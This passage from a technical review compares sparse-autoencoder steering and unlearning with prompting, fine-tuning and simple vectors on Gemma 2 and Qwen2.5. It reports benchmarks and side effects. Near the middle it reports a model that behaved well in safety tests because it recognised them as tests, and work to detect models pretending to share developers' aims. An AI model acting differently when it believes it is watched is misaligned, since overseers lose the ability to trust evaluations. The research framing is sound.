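When an edit is too weak, the output reads like the model's normal output, perhaps with different wording. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3 1.7B with a latent labelled as an AI disclaimer, such as a statement that the model has no feelings. Without steering, 88 per cent of answers contained a disclaimer. At a strength of −500, 73 per cent still did. At −1,000, only 3 per cent did, but 10 per cent of answers had broken down, for example by repeating one word many times.

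Between these extremes, an edit can have a clear effect that its label doesn't predict. Editing a similar disclaimer latent in the Gemma 2 2B chat model at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent. It also raised the share written as "we" from 6 to 100 per cent. The text was as varied as normal, so it had not broken down. At −400, the variety of words fell to about a third of its usual level.

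An edit that is too strong often produces text that keeps its form but loses its content. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised three Gemma 2 latents together by 200, a request for a soup recipe produced the title "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". This joint edit broke 58 per cent of the answers to recipe and other practical requests. Raising just one of the latents by 200 broke none of them, and random steps of the same length as the joint edit broke only 1.7 per cent. The damage therefore can't be predicted from step length alone, and a strength that is safe for one latent may be too high for a group.

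Automatic checks miss some of this damage. In Qwen3 1.7B, raising the disclaimer latent by 500 triggered none of the standard alarms for repeated words or very short answers, but the answers had less than half their usual variety of words, and only 12 of 96 passed a stricter check for repeated phrases. Classifiers for the target behaviour are no better at detecting damage. One of the texts that Eshraghi and colleagues steered towards fear scored 0.98 for fear but ended "I don still coming back into the forest every day".

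Eshraghi and colleagues found that as strength increases, the effect on behaviour levels off, while perplexity stays stable at first and then rises sharply. They chose strengths just below that rise, 30 to 35 for Gemma 2 2B. An average perplexity can hide a few broken texts, so reading some of the output at the chosen strength and the next lower one is also useful.

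## Steering compared with prompts, fine-tuning and simple vectors

Even a latent that steers a model reliably is a poor choice if a sentence in the prompt or a vector averaged from a few examples works better. In AxBench, a large comparison on Gemma 2, prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAE latents by a wide margin. A later study brought SAE latents close to fine-tuning by choosing and labelling them differently, but they still did worse than prompting. Much less is known about how these methods compare on Qwen2.5.

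### How AxBench scores an edit

Wu and colleagues built AxBench from labels for Gemma Scope latents, which language models had written for Neuronpedia. They collected the labels in November 2024 and sampled 500 for each of four sites in the Gemma 2 chat models: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Each label, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling", became a concept that every method had to bring into the model's answers.

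For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions from a public test set, in up to 128 tokens each. GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it related to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

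If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring and published some rated answers. In one, they raised a latent for alcohol and asked the 9B model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much. The ratings were 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score, their harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. In another, they raised a latent for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the sights of Beijing. The ratings were 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 0, although the ordinary average is 1.

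An edit that is too weak also scores 0, because the answer doesn't include the concept. A method therefore does well only if, at some strength, the answer includes the concept and still makes sense. The average over many answers is harder to interpret, because an average of 0.6 could mean that most answers are mediocre, or that four in ten score 1.5 and the rest score 0.

### The methods in the comparison

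For prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, then placed that prompt before each instruction. Most of the other methods learned from 144 short examples per concept. Half were answers to instructions that GPT-4o mini wrote while including the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary answers. A full set of examples cost less than one US cent.

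LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A square matrix of Gemma 2 9B's hidden size has about 12.8 million entries. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, together they have only 28,672 entries. LoReFT, a related method, trains a small edit to the activations instead of the weights.

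Difference in means needs no training. It takes the average activation on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. Wu and colleagues scale the result to length 1 and add a multiple of it to the residual stream.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also produces a single vector $w$, but trains it both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. For each token it computes a detection value, $\max(x \cdot w, 0)$. It then averages the $k$ highest values in the text and adds $w$ times this average to every token. If $k = 2$ and four tokens have the values 4, 2, 0.5 and 0, training adds $3w$ to each token. The loss falls when this edit makes the example answers more likely, and a penalty pushes the values outside the top $k$, here 0.5 and 0, towards zero.

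For SAEs, Wu and colleagues added the decoder direction of the latent that the label came from. Because the other methods used training examples, the researchers also tried a fairer comparison in which they ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated examples with the concept from those without it.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
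| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, labelled latent | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, best-detecting latent | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
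| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

### What the scores show about vectors and latents

Prompting was no better than LoReFT on the 2B model but improved greatly on the 9B model, while SAE latents scored about the same on both. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because these models were trained to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging how well SAEs have captured the model's concepts, but not for someone who only wants the model to talk about baseball.

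Difference in means is the more relevant baseline for an SAE, because both methods add one fixed direction. At layer 20 of the 9B model, difference in means scored 0.322 and the SAE scored 0.191. At layer 31, the scores were 0.158 and 0.140, and difference in means beat the SAE on only 52 per cent of concepts, with ties counting as half a win. The choice between them therefore matters less at late layers, where neither did well.

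The scores also confirm that a good detector can be a poor steering vector. The linear probe separated texts with the concept from texts without it almost as well as any method, with an AUROC of 0.940, but scored only 0.098 for steering. Choosing the best-detecting latent raised the SAE's AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained only to make the example answers more likely also steered poorly, averaging 0.026, though they didn't fix its length at 1 as they did for the others. ReFT-r1, which is trained both to detect the concept and to make the answers more likely, steered far better than either the probe or this vector.

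An SAE offers thousands of directions without labelled examples. To test whether a supervised method could match this, Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to predict a concept's vector from its description. On 500 concepts left out of this training, the predicted vectors scored 0.415 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.466 at layer 20 of the 9B model, worse than vectors trained on examples but much better than SAE latents. However, the concepts came from SAE labels, so the method still relied on SAEs.

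Bad labels are the best reason to doubt that AxBench is fair to SAEs. If a latent makes the model write about horses but its label is "cavalry", answers steered with it may score 0 for concept. Difference in means avoids this problem because its vector is computed from examples written to match the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often focus too much on individual tokens, which explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. A low average could therefore include many good latents. If a third of the latents scored 0.57 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.19, close to the SAE score at layer 20 of the 9B model.

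Results from Arad and colleagues support this explanation. After they filtered the latents by output score, those remaining averaged 0.546 at that layer, not far below LoRA's 0.602, although LoRA's score covers all 500 concepts.

### Addition against clamping

Wu and colleagues steered by adding decoder directions in their main test. In an appendix, they repeated the test with clamping, adding the reconstruction error back. They also tried clamping that can only raise a latent's activation, and a different way of measuring each latent's maximum activation, which sets the scale of the edit.

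| SAE edit | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, maximum from Neuronpedia | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Addition, maximum from AxBench's own data | 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.128 |
| Clamping, upwards only | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 |
| Clamping | 0.088 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

Clamping did about half as well as addition on average, though the two were close at layer 31 of the 9B model. The gap is surprising because the two edits should produce nearly the same text at the same strength. Clamping a latent to $a$ with the error added back is the same as adding $(a - f_i)\,d_i$, and a typical latent is inactive ($f_i = 0$) on nearly every token of an unrelated answer.

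The formula in the appendix may explain the difference. It computes the latent's current value from the encoder row alone, without the bias or the threshold. Suppose this gives −50 for a latent whose true value is 0. Clamping the latent to 10 should add 10 times its direction, but with this formula it adds 60 times. An error like this would also fit a finding that Wu and colleagues call odd, that very low clamping strengths affected the model in much the same way as very high ones. This explanation is a guess, because the formula may only be shorthand for what the code does. Either way, Jørgensen and Hansen got much better scores with clamping, so AxBench's result is a weak reason to avoid it.

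### Relabelled latents on Gemma 2 9B

Jørgensen and Hansen used the Gemma Scope SAEs but replaced the labels. They matched latents at layers 17 and 32 of the 9B model to tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On posts from several forums, steering with these latents scored around 0.6 overall, about the same as LoRA had scored in AxBench but lower than prompting.

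They also steered with 100 random latents and the original Neuronpedia labels. These scored about as poorly as in AxBench, so the improvement doesn't come from another difference in the set-up, such as clamping. In another test, they used the Neuronpedia labels for both random latents and the ones their method had selected. The selected latents still steered better, so their method found better latents as well as better labels.

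On the concept rating alone, the selected latents nearly matched prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following. The published answers are consistent with this. With a latent for posters raised, a request for a concert review produced a text in which the orchestra performed "vibrant posters", and it scored 1 on all three ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering through a latent as controlled damage to the model and do not recommend it for products. They value it more as an experiment, because an edit that produces the labelled concept confirms that the label describes what the latent does.

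The claim that SAEs match LoRA is weaker than it appears, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from Wu and colleagues and did not run LoRA with the new concept labels. Prompting scored clearly higher with the new labels than with the old ones, possibly because "baseball" is easier to understand than a long description of a latent. LoRA might also score higher with the new labels, but it has only been tested on the harder old ones.

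Jørgensen and Hansen also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs and could not steer the model well. They do not identify the cause, which could be the SAEs, the model or settings tuned for Gemma. This result is a reason for caution about using the method on Qwen2.5.

Some faults in the scoring work against SAEs. A latent labelled "training" made the model repeat "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge gave it 0 for concept, although the word is plainly related to physical training. A latent labelled "Spain" also got 0 when it produced a code comment in Spanish. Jørgensen and Hansen also had students rate some answers. The students tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings, but the trial was small and gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method.

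### How far the two results conflict

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 sampled labels per site | the 50 best matches per forum |
| Source of labels | language models | tags chosen by people |
| Layers of the 9B model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Edit | addition in the main test | clamping |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
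| Instructions used to choose the strength | 5 | 15 |
| Instructions used to score it | 5 | 5, repeated with different splits |

The two studies differ less in tuning than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. They write that AxBench used a single strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use three times as many instructions to choose the strength, which made the choice less subject to chance and probably helped a little. But their random latents had the same advantage and still did poorly.

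Differences in how the two studies chose concepts explain most of the conflict. AxBench estimates how well an SAE works for someone who picks a latent by its automatic label, while Jørgensen and Hansen estimate how well it works for someone who can choose among the best-matched latents. In both studies, a random latent with its Neuronpedia label steers poorly, and AxBench's results don't rule out a minority of latents that steer well. A person who needs one particular concept is closer to the situation AxBench measures, because the SAE may have no good latent for that concept.

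Sparsity seems to matter less. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found some correlation between how interpretable SAEs are and how well they steer, and this correlation was strongest for JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0. This might have explained AxBench's result, since the SAEs with labels on Neuronpedia have a fairly high L0. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore used SAEs with an L0 of about 10, then repeated the test with less sparse ones, and the steering scores hardly changed.

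This is compatible with a correlation across many SAEs, because interpretable latents may steer better on average even if careful selection could find 50 good latents in either kind of SAE. But it means a low L0 isn't necessary for steering towards topics, so someone choosing an SAE for Gemma 2 can give more weight to the risks of a low L0, such as latents that mix several concepts.

### Tests on Qwen2.5

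The most encouraging result for Qwen2.5 is Arditi's ablation of ten misalignment latents in the 7B chat model, though Arditi did not compare them with random latents. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE latents with simple vectors on the same model and found that the latents had no effect.

The task was medical triage. Qwen2.5 7B read 400 patient messages, of which physicians had judged 144 to describe a hazard that needed action. The model flagged 65 of these and missed 79. Yet a linear probe on its activations at layer 23 separated the hazardous messages from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues tested whether editing the activations could make the model act on this information. (They also tested an edit to Steerling-8B, a model with built-in labelled concepts. It corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled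 25 of 47 correct answers, and editing random concepts had similar effects.)

For the SAE test, they trained a new SAE at layer 14 and found 3,695 latents significantly associated with hazards. They clamped the top 20 to their average value on the hazards the model had caught, and then to twice that value. For the simple vector, they subtracted the average activation on missed hazards from the average on caught ones, scaled the result to length 1 and added multiples of it at layer 23.

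| Edit to Qwen2.5 7B | Missed hazards corrected, of 79 | Caught hazards lost, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard latents, either strength | 0 | 0 |
| Random latents | 0 | 0 |
| Difference vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Difference vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the SAE edit, and they see fundamental limits to this kind of steering. Their SAE test is too weak to support that conclusion. They trained the SAE on only 62,662 activations, about four for each of its 16,384 latents. Even the smallest public Qwen2.5 projects with known training sizes mostly used thousands per latent. The SAE was also hardly sparse, with an average of 1,455 latents active on each token. Arditi had released a set of trained SAEs for this model in September 2025, although Basu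 and colleagues write that none was available.

The edit may also have been very small. Basu and colleagues chose latents that distinguish hazards from harmless messages. The probe's success suggests that the model represents missed hazards as hazards too, so these latents may already be almost as active on missed hazards as on caught ones. Suppose a latent averages 0.50 on caught hazards and 0.47 on missed ones. Clamping it to 0.50 then raises it by only 0.03 on average. They also tried doubling the target, which gives a larger edit, but nothing stronger. They could have kept raising the strength to see whether the text broke down. If it never did, the edit was probably not reaching the model.

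The difference vector's best result is also less certain than it looks. Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. They also sampled the baseline answers at random but always took the most likely token when steering with vectors. That change could have altered some answers by itself, and may be why a random direction of length 1 seemed to correct seven errors and cause seven others.

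The 79 missed hazards were also not all clearly errors. The program that classified the answers looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked advice in the third person, such as telling a coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. With a better list of phrases, the number of missed hazards fell to 39. Some of the answers that the edits failed to correct may therefore have been right already.

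09Catho's *BrainPatch*, one person's unreviewed experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B, shows why steering tests need a random direction of equal length as a control. Adding a chosen latent's direction at a strength of 16 changed the text by 0.710 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a random direction of the same length changed it by 0.847. Without that comparison, the 0.710 could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the latent did something specific. At a strength of −16, the latent's direction had slightly more effect than the random one (0.731 against 0.698). The test used only six prompts and a poorly trained SAE, so it doesn't show how well SAEs work on Qwen2.5.

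### Whether SAEs are worth more research

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025. Smith and colleagues explain that the team hoped SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. They reasoned that a technique that could do this should already beat simple methods at something useful. Their study of harmful intent was disappointing but would not have changed their plans by itself. Negative results from other groups on probing, unlearning and steering, including AxBench, also influenced them.

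Smith and colleagues do not think any one of these results is decisive, since nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best, but they are concerned that successes have been so hard to find. The few clear wins over other methods mostly came from narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from using regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. They conclude that SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field has probably invested too much in them. They still expect SAEs to help in investigating puzzling behaviour, and want researchers to study why SAEs fail instead of making small improvements in reconstruction. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2.

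Later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader change in the team's approach. The team now looks for tasks with measurable results that bear on safety, instead of trying to understand a model completely, and aims to test exploratory work against such a task after about two weeks. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, which gives the same kind of simple vector as difference in means. Subtracting this vector made the model less likely to notice that it was in a test, so the tests became informative again.

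Nanda says SAEs are good for finding explanations nobody had thought of, but perform worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. Peng and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

Much of the evidence from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 fits this view. SAEs did badly on AxBench, where every concept was known in advance. They did better at finding unexpected things, such as the formatting differences in Smith and colleagues' prompts and the sarcasm latents in Arditi's misaligned model. Jørgensen and Hansen's results are a partial exception, since their tags were known concepts and many of the selected latents steered well. But they used the data to determine which tags had a usable latent, and prompting still outperformed steering.

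Someone who wants to change a behaviour could first use an SAE to find out what the behaviour involves, then write a prompt about it or compute a difference vector from a few dozen examples. Steering with the SAE direction itself is most useful when examples are hard to collect, or when the aim is to test whether the latent affects the behaviour.

*Qwen-Scope* is more optimistic and proposes SAEs as everyday tools for developing models, with uses well beyond steering. Developers could compare the latents that two benchmarks activate to see whether they test the same abilities, or use latents to detect toxic text in several languages. During fine-tuning, they could add a penalty that discourages latents for the wrong language. In reinforcement learning, they could raise latents linked to repetition to make a model produce endless loops, then train it to avoid them. Steering often damages text,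 so it is a poor way to produce good answers, but it can supply the bad examples this training needs.

*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples of steering, both from Qwen3. Suppressing one latent removed stray Chinese from an English answer, and raising another made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style. The paper doesn't report a success rate for either example or compare them with another method. A simple baseline would be a prompt asking for an answer only in English, or for a story in classical Chinese, and AxBench suggests that this would be hard to beat.

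## Removing knowledge or behaviour, and the side effects

Removal is a harder test for an SAE than adding a topic. Steering towards baseball succeeds if baseball appears somewhere in a sensible answer, but a removal has to work however a question is phrased and leave the model's other abilities intact. Suppose an edit hides a dangerous fact for 95 per cent of phrasings. If each phrasing succeeds or fails independently, someone who tries 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of getting the fact. Absorption also matters more for removal, because it can leave a latent inactive on some of the text the edit needs to change.

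### Removing dangerous biology from Gemma

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and the previous-generation Gemma 2B. They took their questions from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge whose biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each.

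A model can pick the right option by luck, so Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For Gemma 2B, that left 172 questions. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same filter to Gemma 2 2B and kept 522. But on 39 of the 172 questions, Gemma 2B chose the correct option in every order even when the prompt left out the question. Some wrong options are evidently easy to spot, so a model could still answer these questions correctly after an edit had removed all its dangerous knowledge.

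They began with a single latent at layer 9 of Gemma 2B, which is active on text about evolution, mutations and natural selection. Their test question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. They clamped the latent to a fixed value only when it was active. At zero, the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99. Values down to −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of A fell and that of C rose, and at about −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. Its score on unrelated questions did not drop until the value went below −30.

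Ablation probably did so little because other latents and the reconstruction error still carried much of the same information. Clamping the latent to a negative value changes the activation more. If the latent is active at 5, ablating it moves the activation by 5, while clamping it to −20 moves the activation by 25. The encoder never produces negative values, so the result may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

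The model's confidence in C also suggests that the edit replaced one answer with another. A model that had only lost the knowledge should guess, and so be right in about six of the 24 orders. Farrell and colleagues found that this edit made the model answer wrongly in 19 orders, but for other latents and questions the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24. A test that uses only one order could therefore count a question as forgotten even though the model answers it correctly in most other orders.

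### The comparison with RMU

Farrell and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They discarded latents that were active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in Wikipedia text, then ranked the rest by how often they were active on papers related to bioweapons. Clamping the top 10 latents raised the model's loss on ordinary web pages less than clamping the top 20 or 50.

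Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method compared with the SAE edits, fine-tunes the model's weights to push activations on dangerous text towards a random direction while keeping those on ordinary text close to their original values. Both methods could remove about the same amount of biology knowledge. The SAE edits did more damage to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but they raised the loss on web text less than RMU did.

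Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. They kept the original latents as triggers but clamped other, randomly chosen latents whenever a trigger was active. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less biology knowledge and raised the loss more, so the chosen directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. There, the encoder may only have been detecting biology, and any large disturbance was enough to spoil the answer.

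Muhamed and colleagues reran both methods on Gemma 2 2B and added their own. The scores below count only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in every order, so that model scores 100 by construction. MT-Bench tests open-ended answers and is scored out of 10.

| Method | Dangerous biology correct | Unrelated questions correct | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
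| Clamping latents wherever they are active | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Clamping latents only on flagged prompts | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

For each method, the table gives the setting that removed the most biology knowledge while keeping at least 99 per cent of the unrelated answers. Muhamed and colleagues chose these settings using the same scores they report, so all the results are probably somewhat optimistic. There were only 305 unrelated questions, so 99.0 and 99.3 per cent differ by one answer.

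### Later methods

Muhamed and colleagues' main idea is to clamp the chosen latents only on flagged prompts and change nothing on others. They flag a prompt if the share of its tokens on which at least one of these latents is active exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of Wikipedia passages stay below. They then clamp all the chosen latents to a negative value on every token, even where the latents were inactive.

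Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent and a prompt has 40 tokens. A question about engineering a virus might activate the latents on 18 tokens, or 45 per cent, and trigger the edit. A history question that mentions smallpox once might activate them on one token, or 2.5 per cent, so it would not be edited. Farrell and colleagues' method would have edited that token. Acting on the whole prompt also covers tokens where a latent fails to activate, provided that the latents activate on enough of the others.

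But the unrelated questions were about history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of biology could still do well on them. Muhamed and colleagues also beat RMU with latents chosen simply by searching Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology". This is an impressive way to choose latents without examples, but such an edit may well block harmless biology too, and the test would hardly reveal it.

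Their experiment with the Harry Potter books is a better test of precision. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the books, then tried to remove the books' content while keeping the model's knowledge from a fan encyclopaedia. The score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the encyclopaedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The score for reproducing passages word for word fell only from 15.8 to 8.7, so the edit was much better at blocking answers about the story than recitation of the text.

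Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, stayed closer to the original method. They raised the level at which a latent triggers the edit, and clamped five latents at layer 7 of the base Gemma 2 2B model to −300. Accuracy on all the WMDP biology questions fell from 58.6 to 29.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 57.1 to 55.2 per cent. RMU lowered biology accuracy to 31.5 per cent with no loss on the unrelated subjects, so the two methods performed about equally well.

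Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone with the model's weights can switch off this kind of edit by deleting the code that clamps the latents. The edit protects a model only when users reach it through a company's servers. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the SAE to guide a change to the weights. It picks latents that are much more active on dangerous text than on harmless text from the same field, then fine-tunes the model with LoRA to make those latents less active on the dangerous text. Other terms in the loss keep the activations on harmless text close to the original model's and help preserve fluency.

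They tried 200 settings for each method, using half of the questions to choose one and the other half to test it. The results for biology in Gemma 2 2B are:

| Measure | No edit | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 55.3% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| School and college biology | 55.3% | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| All subjects | 46.3% | 42.8% | 46.3% |
| Fluency near the topic (0 to 2) | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

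The comparison between CRISP and RMU is the best evidence that SAEs can make unlearning more precise, because it also tests harmless biology. Both methods reduced accuracy on dangerous biology to near chance, but RMU lowered accuracy on ordinary biology by 6.5 percentage points and CRISP by less than one. The CRISP model was still less fluent than the original. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that the removed knowledge may persist elsewhere in the model, and leave open whether a determined attacker could extract it.

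An extreme version of selective editing uses the SAE only as a detector. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, train a linear classifier on latents and replace the model's answer with "I don't know" whenever the classifier detects the unwanted topic. They tested Gemma 3 1B and a small reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Qwen2.5. Both scored 0 per cent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, while accuracy on general subjects fell by 0.5 points for the Qwen-based model and 1.4 for Gemma. A score of zero is well below chance, as expected from a model that declines to answer. The result is useful for someone who wants a filter, but it is not evidence that editing latents removes knowledge. The natural comparison would be a linear probe on the original activations, which could do the same job.

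### Narrower targets

SAEs have done better at removing things much narrower than a field of science. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reduced gender bias in a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, a set-up that SAEBench's SCR test also uses. They found the latents that most affected the classifier's decisions, read the text that activated them, and ablated those that seemed to be about gender.

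Gender and profession always go together in the training data, so a simple vector, taken as the average difference between the two groups, contains both. Separating them normally requires examples of female professors or male nurses. The SAE has separate latents for "she" and for hospital work, so a person can tell which one is irrelevant without such examples. SCR automates this choice, but its scores are too unreliable to confirm how well the method works on Gemma 2.

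Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Sieve*, stopped a model from writing regular expressions in its code. The problem came from a company that used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to find bugs. Marks writes in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the company had already tried and given up on better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Karvonen and colleagues used latents to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and to steer it away. This worked better than directions from supervised probes when few labelled examples were available.

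The SAEs suited the task unusually well. According to Tilde Research's *sieve coding*, they were trained for layers 8, 10 and 12 of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. Training took only about nine hours on an A100 graphics card. The company had not put the method into production when Karvonen and colleagues published it, because it was working on other things. Conmy suggested a simpler method that needs no SAE, which is to check the code every hundred tokens or so and, if it contains a regular expression, go back, insert a comment asking the model not to use one, and continue. The developers objected to this idea.

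*Qwen-Scope* provides weaker evidence. Suppressing one latent, number 6159, removed stray Chinese from an English answer. The Qwen Team found this latent by ranking latents according to how active they were on the faulty answer, then suppressed it while the model generated a new one. This is only one example, and another sample from the unedited model might also have been entirely in English.

Gendered words, regular expressions and Chinese characters are all visible in the text, so a person can recognise the relevant latents and a simple program can check much of the result. Removing them also involves few underlying facts. Dangerous biology consists of thousands of facts, many of which are also part of harmless biology, and a model can express them in ordinary scientific vocabulary. An occasional failure is also more serious in biology, because one leaked protocol may defeat the purpose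 of unlearning, whereas a developer can reject a test that contains a stray regular expression.

None of the three cases involves an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. Arditi's ablation of the ten misalignment latents has come closest to a successful removal in Qwen2.5, but it left some of the misalignment in place.

### Measuring side effects

The usual first check for side effects is a general benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. The subjects closest to the target are the most informative and should have their own score, because an average over all subjects can hide a large loss in one. It also helps to count how often the model picks each option. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62 per cent of questions, up from 25 per cent, so the method had changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions as well as what it knows.

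Loss on unrelated text covers far more situations than a benchmark, but averaging can hide damage that affects few tokens. If the edited latents are active on 0.2 per cent of tokens and the loss on those tokens rises by 1 nat, the average rises by only 0.002 nats. The loss should therefore also be measured separately on the tokens where the edit acts, and on the tokens just after them. It is also worth checking latents one at a time, because Farrell and colleagues found that 3 to 5 per cent of their candidate latents greatly increased the loss without removing any more knowledge.

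Multiple-choice tests do not measure whether a model can still write. Ashuach and colleagues therefore prompted the models to write about both general and sensitive topics, such as genetics and infection, and had a language model rate the text's fluency. Given a harmless opening about carcinogens, the RMU version of Gemma 2 2B repeated one sentence about tobacco smoke, asbestos and radiation. The CRISP version continued with an explanation of mutations.

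The most specific test uses prompts that activate the latent for some other reason. Ashuach and colleagues suppressed several latents in Gemma 2 2B, including 4008, which Neuronpedia labels as being about flowers, and 11127, which it labels as being about financial crises. Latent 4008 is also active on text about viral replication, and latent 11127 on text about poisoning and terrorism. Someone who suppresses them for biosecurity should also ask the model about gardening and banking. For the Chinese latent in Qwen3, the obvious test is an English request to translate a sentence into Chinese.

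Such prompts are easy to collect without labels. An editor can run the model over a large sample of ordinary text, save the passages where the chosen latents are most active, discard those about the target, and turn the rest into prompts. Comparing the model's answers with and without the edit then shows what else the edit changes. The same method works for detectors. Li and colleagues examined some of their false alarms and traced several to latents for a style of answering, including one that was active on openings such as "The correct answer is". This style was common in the examples of unwanted knowledge but had little to do with cybersecurity.

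### Predicting side effects

Testing every candidate latent this way takes time, so it would help to know in advance which ones will cause side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, June 2026) tests whether a latent's properties can predict the side effects of steering with it, using 300 latents from each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

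Duan added each latent's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured two things. One was consistency, or how similar the change in the model's token scores was from passage to passage. If $\Delta_j$ is the change on passage $j$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $N$ passages, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(\Delta_j, \bar\Delta)$$

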